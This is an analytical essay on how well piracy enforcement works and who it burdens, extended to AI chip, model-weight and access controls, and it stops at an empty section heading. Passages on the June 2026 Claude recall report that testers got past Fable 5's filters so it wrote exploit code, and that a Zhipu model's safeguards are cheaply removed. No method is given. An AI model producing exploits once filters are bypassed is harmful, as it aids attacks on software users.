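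Data on downloading suggested the opposite. The market-research firm NPD concluded in 2003 that the RIAA's tactics affected light downloaders more than heavy ones, The Register reported. The number of households downloading fell from 12.7 million in May to 10.4 million in June, while the average for those still downloading rose to 63 files, from 59 in April. Losing light users raises the average even if heavy users download no more than before. The RIAA announced its plan to sue individuals only in the last week of June, so earlier legal threats, or students going home for the summer, may explain more of the fall.

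Early survey results suggested that the lawsuits had reduced music downloading, but network monitoring showed file-sharing traffic growing. The Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers* reported that the share of online Americans who downloaded music fell from 29 per cent in March 2003 to 14 per cent that winter. Some people may have stopped admitting to it in telephone surveys. BigChampagne, a firm that monitored the networks directly, found that traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005.

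The industry replied that broadband connections had more than doubled during the campaign while the number of file-sharing households had grown only modestly, according to IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008). This is a fair point, since the number might have grown as fast as broadband without the lawsuits. Fred von Lohmann, an EFF lawyer, told IP-Watch that the lawsuits had surely deterred some people, perhaps by pushing them towards sharing privately with friends. The RIAA stopped suing new individuals in late 2008.

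### Warning letters in France

France tried a milder penalty with a much higher chance of detection. A 2009 law created an agency called Hadopi, which warned an internet subscriber after the first and second detected infringements. After a third within a year, it could refer the case to a court. The original law let judges suspend the subscriber's internet connection, but the government abolished that penalty in July 2013. Only a fine of up to €1,500 remained, according to a ministerial answer published by the French National Assembly.

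Very few people reached the last stage. The table uses 2019 figures from TorrentFreak's *French Anti-Piracy Agency Generated €87,000 in Fines From €82m in Public Funding* (2020).

| Stage in 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases reported by copyright owners | 9 million |
| First warnings | 619,687 |
| Second warnings | 208,104 |
| Third-stage notices | 4,210 |
| Cases sent to prosecutors | 1,750 |

In its first decade, the French anti-piracy agency Hadopi sent 12.7 million warnings at a cost of €82 million, or about €6.50 each, and courts imposed €87,000 in fines. TorrentFreak's *Seven Years of Hadopi* (2017) reports 583 court decisions and 189 criminal convictions after more than nine million first warnings, or roughly one conviction for every 48,000 first warnings.

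Hadopi did not regard fines as the purpose of its scheme. Its annual report, *Bilan d'activité 2019*, says that the agency detected no repeat offence after 70 per cent of first warnings. The figure would be the same if everyone who received a warning had carried on as before and the agency had a 30 per cent chance of catching and warning each of them again. Someone who moved to a streaming site would also have counted as a success, because the scheme covered only peer-to-peer networks.

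### Two French studies that disagree

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compares iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium before and after March 2009, when debate in the French parliament made France's graduated response law widely known. The data are weekly sales from the four largest labels between July 2008 and May 2011.

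Song sales rose about 25.5 per cent in the other countries and 48 per cent in France, which leaves an effect of 22.5 per cent. The effect on album sales was similar. For songs, the effect was 30 per cent for rap and hip hop, which French listeners pirated most, 17 per cent for rock and pop, and 7 per cent for lightly pirated genres such as classical and jazz. This pattern would be expected if pirates had started buying, though the differences between genres were not statistically significant. The paper discloses that the labels' international trade body paid one of its authors to present the results.

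*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. Of these, 22 per cent said they used peer-to-peer networks illegally and 30 per cent said they used illegal channels that the agency did not monitor, with some people using both. On average, respondents put the chance of detection at 36 per cent. Those who gave higher estimates were no less likely to pirate, after the researchers accounted for the effect of piracy experience on people's beliefs about the risk.

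One reason, in their model, is that a first warning carries no penalty, so a person loses nothing by starting to download and waiting to see whether a letter arrives. The fine matters only to someone who has already had a warning, and just 3.6 per cent of respondents had.

The survey's corrected estimate implies that a rise of ten percentage points in the perceived risk would cut peer-to-peer use by about five points, from 22 per cent to 17. The margin of error includes both no effect and a cut of about ten points. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the law had no real deterrent effect, but their figures are too imprecise to show whether it did.

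Both studies can be right, partly because the rise in sales was small compared with the amount of piracy. iTunes sold about 90,000 extra songs a week, or 4.7 million a year. If France had 40 million internet users and 22 per cent of them used peer-to-peer networks, that is about half a song per pirate per year. iTunes sales could therefore rise by a large percentage while pirates hardly changed their behaviour.

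The studies also cover different periods. Sales rose in spring 2009, about 18 months before the agency sent its first warning, so the letters cannot have caused the rise. Arnold and colleagues attribute it to public education about legal music. Danaher and colleagues could not separate the effect of education from that of fear of penalties, but they note that the agency's publicity did not begin until mid-2010. That leaves news coverage as the explanation, and it told people that a law was coming and that legal shops existed.

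Some of the deterrence probably came from misunderstanding. In the 2012 survey, 68 per cent wrongly thought the agency monitored direct downloads from websites, and 12 per cent thought it could detect friends swapping hard drives. People who knew many pirates put the risk of detection about ten points lower than others did. They were also the only group in which the survey found signs of a move from monitored to unmonitored networks. The scheme may therefore have deterred people who misunderstood it while better-informed pirates moved to networks it didn't monitor, which fits the earlier distinction between naïve and sophisticated offenders.

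Arcom (2025), the regulator that absorbed Hadopi, reports that peer-to-peer use has fallen by 80 per cent and defends the warning letters as a unique teaching tool despite their cost. It also concedes that illegal consumption remains high and keeps changing form.

### The court ruling on the French scheme

Everyone whose data the agency handled also lost some privacy. A list of downloaded films can reveal a person's sexual orientation, and the agency linked such lists to names. On 30 April 2026 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the scheme broke EU law. According to its *Protecting copyright from piracy*, French law did not require internet providers to store the identifying data separately, and it let the regulator link data to a person more than twice without prior authorisation.

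According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, first and second warnings may continue, so the ruling mainly obstructs the step that leads to punishment. Musset (2026) reported in *Piratage* that four associations went back to court in September because the government had not repealed the unlawful provisions.

### Sweden's short-lived scare

Sweden relied only on making infringers easier to identify. From April 2009 a copyright owner could ask a court to make an internet provider identify the user of an IP address, which had been much harder before. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and Music Sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent in the first six months, but that both effects then almost disappeared.

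The economists' likely explanation is weak enforcement. Copyright owners brought few cases, and people who had stopped pirating when the law took effect could see that nothing was happening to those who continued. Sweden's law therefore deterred people only while they overestimated how strictly it would be enforced. An evaluation that ended in September 2009 would have made the law look very successful, so early results from any new control, including the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, need to be read with caution.

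### Closing the services

Closing a service requires far fewer defendants. InformationWeek's *100 P2P Users Produce 75% Of Files Downloaded* describes research that traced three-quarters of the files downloaded on BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system, to about 100 uploaders. These uploaders made money from advertising and paid subscriptions. The RIAA had pursued 300 times as many people.

Replacements appear quickly when a file-sharing service is shut down. After the courts shut down Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, users moved to Aimster and AudioGalaxy, then to Kazaa and LimeWire, and then to eDonkey and BitTorrent. EFF points out that one unemployed programmer wrote most of BitTorrent in his spare time.

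In January 2012 American prosecutors closed Megaupload, a file-sharing website, and charged its founder, Kim Dotcom, and several colleagues. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2013) compared countries where Megaupload had been popular with those where it had not, and estimated that the closure raised major studios' digital film revenues by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found that cinema revenues rose only for the biggest releases and fell for some medium-sized ones, perhaps because people who watched pirated copies had been recommending the films to people who bought tickets.

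Dotcom was still in New Zealand fighting extradition more than a decade later, though two of his colleagues pleaded guilty there and went to prison in 2023. The closure affected lawful customers immediately. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio, had stored his business's footage on Megaupload and had to ask an American court to help him get it back.

German police closed kino.to, the country's most popular illegal streaming site, in June 2011. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked individual users' clicks before and after the closure. Piracy dropped sharply, but only briefly. Users found other sites, new ones opened, and few people switched to licensed services. Several sites now shared the market that kino.to had dominated, so a second raid would have achieved less. Police found much the same with encrypted phones after Sky ECC and Anom.

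The Megaupload and kino.to findings can both be true, because a studio gains if even a few users rent a film while their usual site is down, even if the rest return to piracy. The size of the effect depends on how good the next-best illegal site is. A Chinese laboratory that loses its smuggler has to find another one or use domestic chips. Both are much harder to get than a new streaming site, so closures should do more lasting damage to chip smuggling than to film piracy.

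### Blocking and its bystanders

Governments increasingly order other companies to block pirate sites, because the operators are often out of reach. According to Musset (2026), in *Le Conseil d'État tranche*, the Conseil d'État confirmed in July 2026 that Arcom can impose such orders on companies like Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors.

Thousands of unrelated websites can share one of Cloudflare's internet addresses, so blocking that address takes all of them offline. Italy's Piracy Shield, a system for blocking illegal sports broadcasts within minutes, briefly cut Italians off from Google Drive in October 2024. Football fans can usually find another stream, but a small shop may not know why its site has disappeared. A June 2026 article in Techdirt's *hadopi* archive, which is strongly critical of such schemes, also argues that Spain's blocks lack oversight.

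### Printers that received infringement notices

Copyright owners send most notices automatically, and American law lets them do so without a judge's approval. Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy (2008) tested how the senders chose their targets.

On BitTorrent, a server called a tracker keeps a list of the computers sharing each file. Some trackers let a computer register under an address that was not its own, and some monitoring firms treated the list as proof without checking that the computer at that address held any part of the file. Researchers registered the addresses of printers and a wireless access point at their university, and received infringement notices for these devices, which could not have downloaded a film. A malicious user could have framed a neighbour in the same way. Careful pirates could also avoid being identified by using a VPN that keeps no records.

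The error rate for real notices is unknown, but at the scale of the French scheme, a rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 9,000 mistaken first warnings by 2017, compared with 583 court decisions. A mistaken warning does the recipient little harm, while being wrongly sued in the United States costs thousands of dollars.

Even a correct IP address identifies an account rather than a person. In 2012 a lawyer for Digital Sin, an adult-film company, told a New York court that an estimated 30 per cent of the names supplied by internet providers did not belong to the downloader. Those account holders might be parents, flatmates or neighbours who shared a wireless connection with the downloader.

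Film companies still sue in bulk. Strike 3 Holdings, which owns adult films, files thousands of American lawsuits a year against unnamed subscribers and has become the country's most frequent copyright plaintiff. As early as 2003, another pornography company, Titan Media, offered the people it had identified a choice between a potentially embarrassing lawsuit and "amnesty" if they bought the videos. Innocent people can also settle to avoid embarrassment, so a settlement is poor evidence of guilt or innocence.

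### Internet providers and the Cox ruling

Record companies also tried to make internet providers enforce copyright. In 2019 a jury ordered Cox Communications, a large American provider, to pay them $1 billion because it had kept serving customers after repeated automated notices of their alleged piracy. An appeals court threw out that sum but held Cox partly responsible. The companies had a strong argument, since Cox had disconnected only a few dozen customers for piracy but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

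A provider facing that kind of bill has a strong incentive to disconnect an account after a few notices without checking whether they are accurate. The account might belong to a university, a hospital or a hotel with thousands of users. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough.

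The ruling protects bystanders from being disconnected as a precaution, but it also takes away copyright owners' most powerful means of enforcement in the United States and may send them back to suing households. The November 2026 chip rule takes the opposite approach and deliberately makes data centres responsible for their customers. A data centre with 30 large customers can investigate each one, but an internet provider with six million households cannot.

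### Research on copy protection

Since 1998 American law has also prohibited people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, or distributing tools for doing so, even if they never copy anything illegally. Anyone who sells pirated films already risks prosecution for the copying, so the extra prohibition most affects people who break locks for other reasons, such as security researchers, who do it as part of their job.

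In 2000 a music-industry group invited the public to try to defeat its new copy protection. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues succeeded, but withdrew their paper from a conference in April 2001 after the industry threatened legal action. They presented it that August, after filing their own lawsuit. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov, who had come to Las Vegas to speak about weaknesses in electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped his case, and a jury acquitted his employer.

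Delaying publication for legal reasons can harm people who have never heard of the law. In 2005 Felten and his student Alex Halderman found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs created security holes in customers' computers. They spent several weeks consulting lawyers before they felt able to publish. More people played the discs during that time, and another researcher exposed the software first.

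The Library of Congress can grant exemptions from the US ban on bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, and it reviews them every three years. Since 2016, one exemption has covered good-faith security research. In October 2024, the Library refused an exemption for researchers who bypass the safeguards of AI models to study bias and other harms. The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the platforms' power to close their accounts, which copyright law does not control.

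### Did cheap legal services do more?

Many people credit services such as Netflix and Spotify, rather than enforcement, with the decline of file sharing. TorrentFreak noted that Hadopi, an enforcement agency with little reason to exaggerate other causes, attributed the fall in its own caseload mainly to changes in how people watch and listen and to unprecedented growth in legal services.

The television network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, while the law and the penalties for piracy stayed the same. *Converting Pirates without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) found that piracy of NBC's programmes then rose by about 11 per cent relative to other networks' programmes. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) found that Spotify displaces both piracy and paid downloads.

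Legal supply alone was not enough to curb piracy, at least at first. By January 2008 iTunes had been open for almost five years, yet the industry estimated that 95 per cent of music downloads were still unauthorised. Unlimited listening for a monthly fee competed with free copies much better than 99-cent songs did, and EFF had proposed something similar at $5 a month. Enforcement may also have helped the new services by making illegal sites less reliable and persuading investors that people would pay. No study has tested enforcement and legal supply separately in otherwise similar countries for long enough to rank them. However, the effects of enforcement alone mostly faded or stayed modest, while the legal services kept their customers.

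Governments can offer the same bargain to everyone except the main targets of chip controls, because the controls exist to keep chips from them. A Malaysian university that can buy a single server without a licence, for example, has no reason to look for one on the grey market.

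## Restrictions on publishing and downloading model weights

A finished AI model is a set of files that is cheap to copy. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an external drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a gigabit internet connection. Governments can try to control these files when a company sends closed weights abroad, when a developer publishes weights for everyone, or when someone downloads a foreign model. American officials and legislators have drafted controls of each kind, but most remain proposals, and BIS never enforced the export licence requirement it adopted in 2025. The design of these controls is therefore the main evidence of whom they would affect.

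### Licences to export closed weights

The Biden administration's export category covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the category left out any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the exemption could grow as developers published larger models. If a laboratory in any country, including China, had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported closed models below that figure without a licence under this category.

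Companies with closed models sell access to them and seldom have a reason to hand over a copy, so theft is a greater danger than sale. Licensing cannot directly stop thieves, but it can still make developers protect the copies they store abroad. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* lists security conditions for models stored in riskier countries as one of the framework's three main parts. BIS also warned American cloud companies about customers that were US subsidiaries of foreign firms. Such a customer could have a model trained in Virginia, then ask for the weights and get them abroad without theft.

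Staff at a few large developers and cloud companies were therefore most at risk of punishment, probably over mistakes in storing or transferring files. A hacker in another country would have been as hard to reach as a chip buyer in Shenzhen, and prosecutors could already charge an employee who copied the weights with stealing trade secrets.

A future version of the rule could burden more people. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreign national access to weights probably counts as releasing technology, and so as a deemed export. Unless the rule exempted staff, a laboratory might need licences for many of its own engineers.

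### Who publishes open weights

The developer of a major open-weight model is easy to find, because publishing is a public act and few companies can afford the training. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists 18 key releases from eight developers between February 2023 and August 2026. Every entry links to the same download site, Hugging Face. In the terms of the earlier model, the detection rate for a publishing ban would be close to 100 per cent.

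An American ban on publishing model weights would bind OpenAI and Amazon, but Moonshot could keep publishing from Beijing. Nine of the ten releases on Lambert's list since the start of 2025 came from Chinese companies, and the other came from OpenAI. Washington could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models, but users could still download them from a site in China.

Hobbyists publish weights too. Many compress an existing model to run on a home computer, or train it a little further, and post the result. They are as visible as Amazon but have no legal department. A ban only above a compute threshold would spare nearly all of them. A ban on distributing any copy of a restricted model would make them the easiest people to punish.

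### What an American publishing ban would change

The effect of a national ban depends on how good the best foreign model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests to measure how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. The table shows the results as of 3 December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Days behind |
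|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | Open | 323 | 177 |

If Washington had banned American companies from publishing weights in November, just before Amazon released Ergo, the best downloadable model would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. A fraudster or a foreign intelligence service would have lost almost nothing. The ban would have hurt Amazon and users who need an open model but cannot use a Chinese one, such as some government contractors.

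The calculation is limited because the index measures general ability, and a model that scores lower overall could still be better at a dangerous task. Laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka points out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and puts open models about 4.4 months behind.

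A ban would have mattered more when American developers led. SemiAnalysis found that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, only when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. That December, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that nearly matched OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. Stopping Meta's release might have held back open models by up to five months. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it, since a bank can repair a lot of software in five months, but only if someone tells it what to repair.

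### If China also restricted releases

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which might cover only future models. At a legal roundtable in May, experts had proposed a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive models or sending them abroad.

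Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop releases whenever it chose but had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a ban, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach a large audience. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely trigger. Open releases bring Chinese companies customers, investors and goodwill, and undercut expensive American services. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so no general ban was in force by then.

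Suppose China stopped all new releases and American companies continued. Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain in circulation, but the model would fall one day further behind the closed models every day. After 84 days it would be 177 days behind, which is how far American open models trail the closed ones now. If the American open models kept that distance, they would have caught up with Kimi by then, and the best open model would be about six months behind instead of three.

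If both countries stopped publishing weights, the gap would keep growing, reaching 93 + 365 = 458 days, or about 15 months, after a year, unless a leak or a developer elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, shortened it. Chinese state laboratories would still have their own unpublished models. Criminals who cannot train their own models would be left with older ones, as would researchers, hobbyists and small firms.

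Chip controls could have a similar effect without any publishing ban. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new model arrives 64 days behind the closed ones, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and then falls back a day at a time until the next release:

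average gap = gap at release + (time between releases ÷ 2)

The average is about 155 days with six months between releases and about 246 days with 12 months. Other Chinese developers would fill some of that gap, but they also depend on advanced chips. This route does not restrict American publishers, but it deprives Moonshot's users of newer models.

### Is a publishing ban worth its cost?

The best evidence for limits on open model weights comes from hacking. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, an American AI company reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits by itself. The company judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards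 takes a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

A skilled agency can build its own tools, so limits on publishing model weights would mainly hinder people who need ready-made ones. Such people often give up when the convenient route closes, as casual users did when the official Tornado Cash website went offline. But they may not be downloading the strongest models. Webster notes that running one at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a petty criminal would probably use it through a hosting company. That company can refuse a customer, and pressure on it would not affect researchers' own copies.

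Opponents of limits reply that open models should be judged by how much danger they add to what people could already do. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this added danger the marginal risk of open models. They argued for comparing open models with closed models, search engines and other existing tools, and found too little evidence at the time to say how large the marginal risk was. The exploit-building reported in 2026 is much stronger evidence of danger than anything available then.

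The same reasoning still favours Amazon. With Kimi K3.1 Pro already public, a weaker model adds little that a criminal could not get elsewhere, so most of the added risk comes from whoever publishes the strongest model. Supporters of limits can object that every company except the leader could use this excuse, and that the leader could point to the next company close behind. That is a good argument for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but a much weaker one for an American ban on its own.

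Some benefits of downloadable weights come from models far weaker than the strongest. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A limit based on capability would not affect these users. It would affect researchers who study how advanced models work internally, because they need the strongest weights and a hosted service returns only answers.

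### Prison for downloading a model

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's new model alarmed investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reports that anyone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could have faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Companies could have been fined up to $100 million (TechInformed, 2025). The bill had not become law by October 2026, when Zhou found no general ban in force.

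Such a law would have been much easier to enforce against companies than individuals. A hobbyist can keep a copy on a computer that never goes online. If a million Americans had downloaded a Chinese model and prosecutors had charged 20 of them a year, each person's annual risk would have been one in 50,000. Even if every defendant had received the maximum sentence, the expected penalty would have been $20 and about three and a half hours in prison. The recording industry's lawsuits had the same problem on a smaller scale, ruining a few people while most kept sharing files.

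If Chinese models were banned, Airbnb could not easily hide its use of them, because many employees know which model a service runs on. Its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models include an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A company that size would stop using them long before it faced prosecution. Small firms would probably stop as well, though some might not know that a product they had bought contained a Chinese model.

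US officials have since considered milder measures. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters story, described a plan to make companies such as Airbnb post their use of Chinese models on their websites. Days later, the House committees' report singled out Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In the parts of the report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three had broken a law. Firms that answer investigators' questions or disclose honestly bear the burden of bad publicity for a lawful choice.

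Officials have also considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, but Zhipu's case suggests that this would not keep Americans from getting their models. Zhipu is on the list, and its weights are still public. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology without a licence. But the list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, and someone who downloads a free file sends it nothing. Listing would make it harder for a laboratory to buy chips and might lead cautious American firms to avoid its models, but it would not stop a determined user from downloading them.

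### Government devices and government suppliers

Governments can more easily control their own equipment. Texas, New York and several other states barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, without restricting private users. An agency can enforce such a ban by blocking the app on the phones it issues, and an employee who gets around the block risks discipline at work rather than prison.

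Two federal proposals from 2026 would extend the principle to suppliers. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced in October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and software built on those models. Zhou notes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban models from a list of Chinese developers, and "derivative models", from the Defense Department. Derivative models include those substantially derived from a restricted model through further training, compression, merging with another model or distillation.

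Without this definition, a supplier could rename a Chinese model and sell it as its own. But the definition also makes compliance hard to prove. Suppose a ten-person firm in Ohio sells a document-search tool to an army base. The firm rents its model from an American vendor, which built it from a compressed copy of the Chinese model Qwen that a hobbyist had posted under another name. The firm may have no way to know this. A large contractor can demand written assurances and pay for an audit, but the small firm can only ask. The vendor has a reason to lie, because admitting the model's origin would lose it the contract.

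The House committees defend early action by pointing to Huawei and ZTE. The American phone carriers that kept buying the two companies' cheap equipment after a congressional committee warned about it in 2012 were mostly small and rural. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A late ban on Chinese models could also be hardest on small buyers. Replacing a model that a company runs itself can take months, though it doesn't involve removing physical equipment.

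The committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A ban on publishing American weights would work directly against both the recommendations and the bill.

### Removing copies after a leak

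Anthropic's attempt to remove leaked source code in 2026 shows how hard it is to recall files once they spread. On 31 March the company released an update to its coding tool, Claude Code, that accidentally included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the tool's source code, though not the weights of the Claude models. Developers posted copies of the code on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, and Anthropic sent takedown notices under US copyright law.

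GitHub tracks forks, which are copies of a project that stay linked to the original. It disabled an entire network of more than 8,100 repositories, or project folders, because the network's size exceeded 100 and Anthropic had claimed that most forks infringed as much as the original (PiunikaWeb, 2026). GitHub applied the same rule to an Anthropic notice in March 2025 and took down 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025).

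PiunikaWeb also describes a developer who lost a fork that contained none of the leaked code. Checking each repository would have prevented such errors, but at five minutes each it would have taken about 675 hours. The takedown also missed copies. Forks that GitHub can trace are the easiest to remove, while copies on laptops or other sites are not part of any fork network. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes Claw-Code, a rewrite that followed the takedowns. Most of the people who lost repositories were developers who had copied openly, under their own accounts.

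Leaked weights would be easier to remove in some ways. Few sites will host a terabyte file for free, and nobody can rewrite a model from memory as a programmer can rewrite a program. A site can also recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. But changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so the site would catch only people who reposted an unaltered copy. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, a developer whose model leaked might have no basis for a takedown notice.

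## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

A company can withdraw a hosted model in an evening. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026, and both were offline three days later. Fable 5 was open to the public and had filters that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of cyber-defence partners in Project Glasswing.

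At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before the company could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg (2026). "Foreign person" covers almost anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

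### What the testers reported

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

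Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Those tested also included the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which American licensing rules could not keep from a Chinese intelligence agency.

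Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that result, but at least one outside expert also thought the alarm was misplaced. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security researcher Kate Moussouris, who argued that the testers had made ordinary defensive requests and that a developer could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

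*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a very different account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific enough for others to repeat, while Sacks's account, as Rozenshtein summarises it, includes no such comparison.

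Even if the government did not think this demonstration was dangerous, it could still worry about the next one. Only filters keep Fable 5's public users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company also expects somebody to find a universal bypass eventually. But this is an argument for better filters, because a licence based on nationality would still let an American criminal use the same bypass.

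### Who lost access

| Group | What it lost | What it could still use |
|---|---|---|
| American customers | Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other models |
| Foreign customers | Fable 5 | The same |
| Security teams in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 | The same, all weaker than Mythos 5 at this work |
| UK AI Security Institute | The models it was testing | Other companies' models and older Claude models |
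| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Older Claude models |
| A hostile intelligence service | Any Fable 5 accounts it had opened | The same, and Kimi K2.7 |

Everyone still had a comparable tool for the tasks in the Amazon report. For harder security work, the defenders Anthropic had already vetted lost the most, because only they had lawful access to Mythos 5. The withdrawal did not affect intelligence services that had never had access to it. Just Security notes that some allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

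Nobody in the table was punished for breaking a rule, since no rule restricted access to the models until the letter arrived. If Anthropic did refuse Sacks's request, it refused something the government had no published power to demand. For about 18 days, the order burdened everyone who had used the models lawfully.

### Was it aimed at adversaries?

Lutnick told Anthropic he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On that account, the order is the clearest case among AI controls of a rule aimed at adversaries that affected everyone. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 20,000 of 200 million users had worked for hostile intelligence services, one in 10,000 people who lost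 access would have been an intended target.

The order itself imposed the burden on foreigners. Harvard Law Review points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet he restricted every foreign national. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' identities, but Canadians and Britons would have lost it even with those checks.

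Sacks's account also suggests that the order was aimed at Anthropic. If the government wanted the company to repair or withdraw Fable 5, the worldwide licence requirement put pressure on it by cutting off access. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order while Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. This evidence does not prove a political motive, since Fable 5 was newer than its rivals and Amazon's warning concerned only Anthropic, but it is harder to reconcile with a failed attempt to single out Chinese and Russian spies.

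A future order could spare Americans if companies knew their users' citizenship. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it can collect this data. Lawyers at Steptoe expect global firms to sort staff by citizenship to decide who may use which tool. Honest users would then give up privacy, while a foreign agency could still borrow or buy an American's account.

### The terms of return

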